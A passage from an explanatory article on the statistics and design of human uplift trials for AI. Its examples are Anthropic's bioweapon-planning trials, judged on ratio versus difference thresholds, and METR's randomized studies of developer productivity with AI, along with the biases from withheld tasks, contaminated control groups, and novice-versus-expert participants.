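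A human uplift trial therefore measures both what the model can do and how well people use it. This is the elicitation problem again, with a person writing the prompts. If people get better at using AI, the gain can grow while the model stays the same. The measured gain is the right figure for how much today's users benefit, but it may understate what a skilled user could achieve, so the model's score on its own is a useful second measurement.

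### A ratio and a difference for the same result

Anthropic reported another uplift trial in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet access, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its usual safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| | Average score | Gain | Ratio | Normalized gain |
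| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% | | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 17 | 1.70 | 0.23 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 38 | 2.53 | 0.51 |

The same result can be reported as Opus 4 adding 38 points or multiplying the score by 2.5, and the choice of measure can lead to different decisions. Anthropic's analysis was that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of at least 5, or a difference of at least 80 points, would create significant additional risk.

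Because the control group scored 25%, neither upper limit could be reached. Even if everyone in the Opus 4 group had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 4 and the difference 75 points. Either limit can be reached only if the control group scores 20% or less, and at exactly 20% both require a perfect score. Below 20%, the ratio always reaches its limit first, so the 80-point limit never changes the verdict. If the control group scored 10%, for example, an aided score of 50% would meet the ratio limit, while the difference limit would require 90%.

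Ratios are also sensitive to small errors in a low control score. Anthropic gives the control score as 25% ± 13% without explaining the ±. If it is the spread between participants, the average for nine people has a standard error of about 4 points. A control score of 21% instead of 25% would have raised the gain only from 38 points to 42, but the ratio from 2.5 to 3.0, above the limit of 2.8. If both groups had the same spread, a rough 95% interval for the ratio would run from 1.7 to 3.6.

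Anthropic judged 2.53 close enough to the 2.8 threshold that it could not rule out the need for AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of safeguards, and it released Opus 4 with those safeguards. That was sensible given how small the trial was. Graders also gave partial credit. Every participant made at least one error that Anthropic classed as a critical failure, so every group would have scored zero if graders had passed only plans without such errors.

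Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on the claim. Suppose a model raises the success rate of one harmful project from 1% to 5% and of another from 15% to 75%. The ratio is 5 in both cases, but over 100 attempts the model adds 4 successes to the first project and 60 to the second. The difference is the number of extra successes to expect per attempt, while the ratio is how many times larger the existing risk becomes. If the starting rate is tiny, the risk can still be small even when the ratio is large.

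The choice between a difference and a ratio can also change which trial seems more alarming. AI added 13.5 points on cell culture in the Active Site trial and about 12 points on the computer-based questions, but the ratios of results with AI to results without it were 1.25 and 3.4, respectively.

### Experienced developers who worked more slowly with AI

In software, the evaluation group METR measured time instead of success. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that they wanted to do anyway. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned each task to one condition.

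When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tools they liked or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines, even though some of these use AI behind the scenes. The researchers measured the effect as

average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed than without it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

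Before the study, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. People can therefore be wrong about whether a tool helped them, even right after using it on several of their own tasks, so a survey of satisfied users can't replace a condition without AI.

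Because AI was optional, developers who knew exactly when it would help could have avoided most of the lost time by using it only then. The slowdown suggests that they often misjudged when it would help. The trial measured the effect of allowing AI, much as the skill-file trials measured the effect of making skills available.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They stress that many of the likely causes are specific to this setting. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and had high quality standards, and the developers knew them well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Earlier experiments with simpler, artificial coding tasks had found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster.

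The trial had only 16 developers, so it could not settle how AI affects programmers in general. But its design has an advantage over studies that count lines of code or completed tasks, because the developers defined every task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. AI can raise those counts without any extra work being done, by making code longer or leading people to split one job into three.

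### Tasks that people will not do without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who were also in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

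METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

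To see how this affects the result, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 ordinary tasks | 140 | 126 | 10% |
| 30 tasks that suit AI | 60 | 12 | 80% |
| All 100 tasks | 200 | 138 | 31% |

If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial will find a saving of 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the missing tasks are absent from both conditions. The comparison is still fair, but only for work that people are willing to do without AI. As AI improves, people are willing to do less of their work without it, and the trial may show little change while the real benefit grows.

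Dropping a task after the assignment is a different problem because it makes the comparison itself unfair. Some developers in the second study were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose four tasks take 1, 1, 2 and 8 hours without AI, and AI halves each time. The average is 3 hours without AI and 1.5 hours with it. If people abandon the 8-hour task when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to 1.33 hours, and AI appears to make the work 12.5% slower even though it halves the time for every task.

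Recording the time had also become difficult. Some developers started another task while an AI agent worked on the first, so it was unclear how many hours belonged to each. Others told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, or that they had started choosing the kinds of task that AI was good at.

METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The missing tasks probably make the measured saving too small, so the true saving may be well above 4% or 18%, though METR can't say by how much.

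Each alternative has a drawback. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, which would stop participants from choosing them but make the work less realistic. They could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would discourage developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would put off even more of those who dislike working without AI and require more participants to detect the same effect. METR is also considering shorter, better-paid experiments, in which people might accept working without AI.

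### Control groups that change

These difficulties are common. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift trials. The interviews covered 16 trials, most often in biology, with a median of 110 participants. The research organisation RAND published the first version of the study in March 2026.

The practitioners' trials differed in what the control group could use. Some allowed only basic internet search, while others allowed other software or access to human experts. One interviewee noted that programmers had automatic code completion long before they had AI assistants, so a trial of an assistant always measures its benefit over some earlier tool.

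Anthropic gave the control group in its biology trials the internet because it was the most easily accessible alternative to an AI model. That choice becomes harder to defend as other AI models become just as accessible. A trial measuring what AI adds in total should give the control group no AI, while a trial measuring what one new model adds should give it the models people can already get.

The second comparison can hide a large change if researchers keep updating the baseline. Suppose novices score 20% with the internet, 35% with one model, 50% with its successor and 65% with the one after that. Each model adds 15 points to the previous score, which may look tolerable, but the total increase is 45 points. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. Keeping an internet-only group in every trial would show the total increase, as long as researchers can still provide internet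 access without AI.

AI can also leak into the control group. In a drug trial, people in the control group usually can't get hold of the drug, but almost anyone can open a chatbot. Suppose a model raises scores from 40% to 60% for everyone who uses it. If 90% of the AI group uses it and 30% of the control group does so secretly, then

A = 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58

U = 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46

and the measured gain is 12 points instead of 20. People can also pass on what they learned from a model to friends in the other group, which has a similar effect. Active Site kept the groups in separate spaces and gave everyone study laptops that blocked whatever their group was not allowed to use. In its exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

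People also differ in their skill with AI. One interviewee expected that someone who had never used AI would gain little from it at first, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. In a large trial, random assignment spreads skilled users fairly evenly across the two groups, which keeps the comparison fair, but the result applies only to people with similar experience. Researchers can train everyone beforehand, as Active Site did, or report results separately for experienced and inexperienced users.

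The model may change during a trial. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial found that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. In the Active Site trial, GPT-5 became available on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, and the trial ended on August 22. The result therefore applies to access to a changing set of models, most of them older than these two.

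Even a perfect trial is soon out of date. The Active Site results appeared six months after the last session. In an essay for METR, one of the trial's authors counts four leading models released while the trial was running. He says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. This would work only if companies can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not protect against a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download.

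Paskov and colleagues also report that people often confuse how well users do with a model now with how well they could do after several years of practice. Safety decisions often depend on the later ability, but a trial measures the current one, so its result will probably be too low as an estimate of what users could do with practice.

### Novices and experts

A trial with novices may be testing the wrong people. Someone with training, money and colleagues is much closer than a beginner to being able to cause serious harm, so a smaller amount of help could matter more. Experts can also ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. A model might therefore help them a lot even if it barely helps a beginner who can't yet handle the equipment. Anthropic, for example, thinks Claude Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards.

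Novices still matter because there are so many of them. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the risk that far more people could attempt something dangerous if AI let ordinary people do what once took years of training. The Active Site trial also measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Its author at METR accepts that it directly tested only one kind of threat, and he calls for trials with experts. He expects those to be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the work is new.

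Some trials have tested trained people. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists who had PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained.

| | Participants or runs | Average critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
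| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than an internet-only group of six, but nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. The model alone did about as well as the biologists who used it, so the biologists' training seems to have added little to the protocols, though with groups this small, a modest contribution could easily have gone unnoticed. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from an earlier trial in which people had four days instead of three, so it does not show that Opus 4.6 was less helpful.

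Experts may gain less from a model than less experienced people do. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies of AI at work tended to find larger benefits for less experienced people, and the highly experienced developers in their own study lost time when they used AI. Experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic also found that it helped most in the areas they knew least, though one of them warned that people may fail to notice a model's mistakes outside their own field. A gain measured among experts is therefore weak evidence of what novices would gain, and vice versa.
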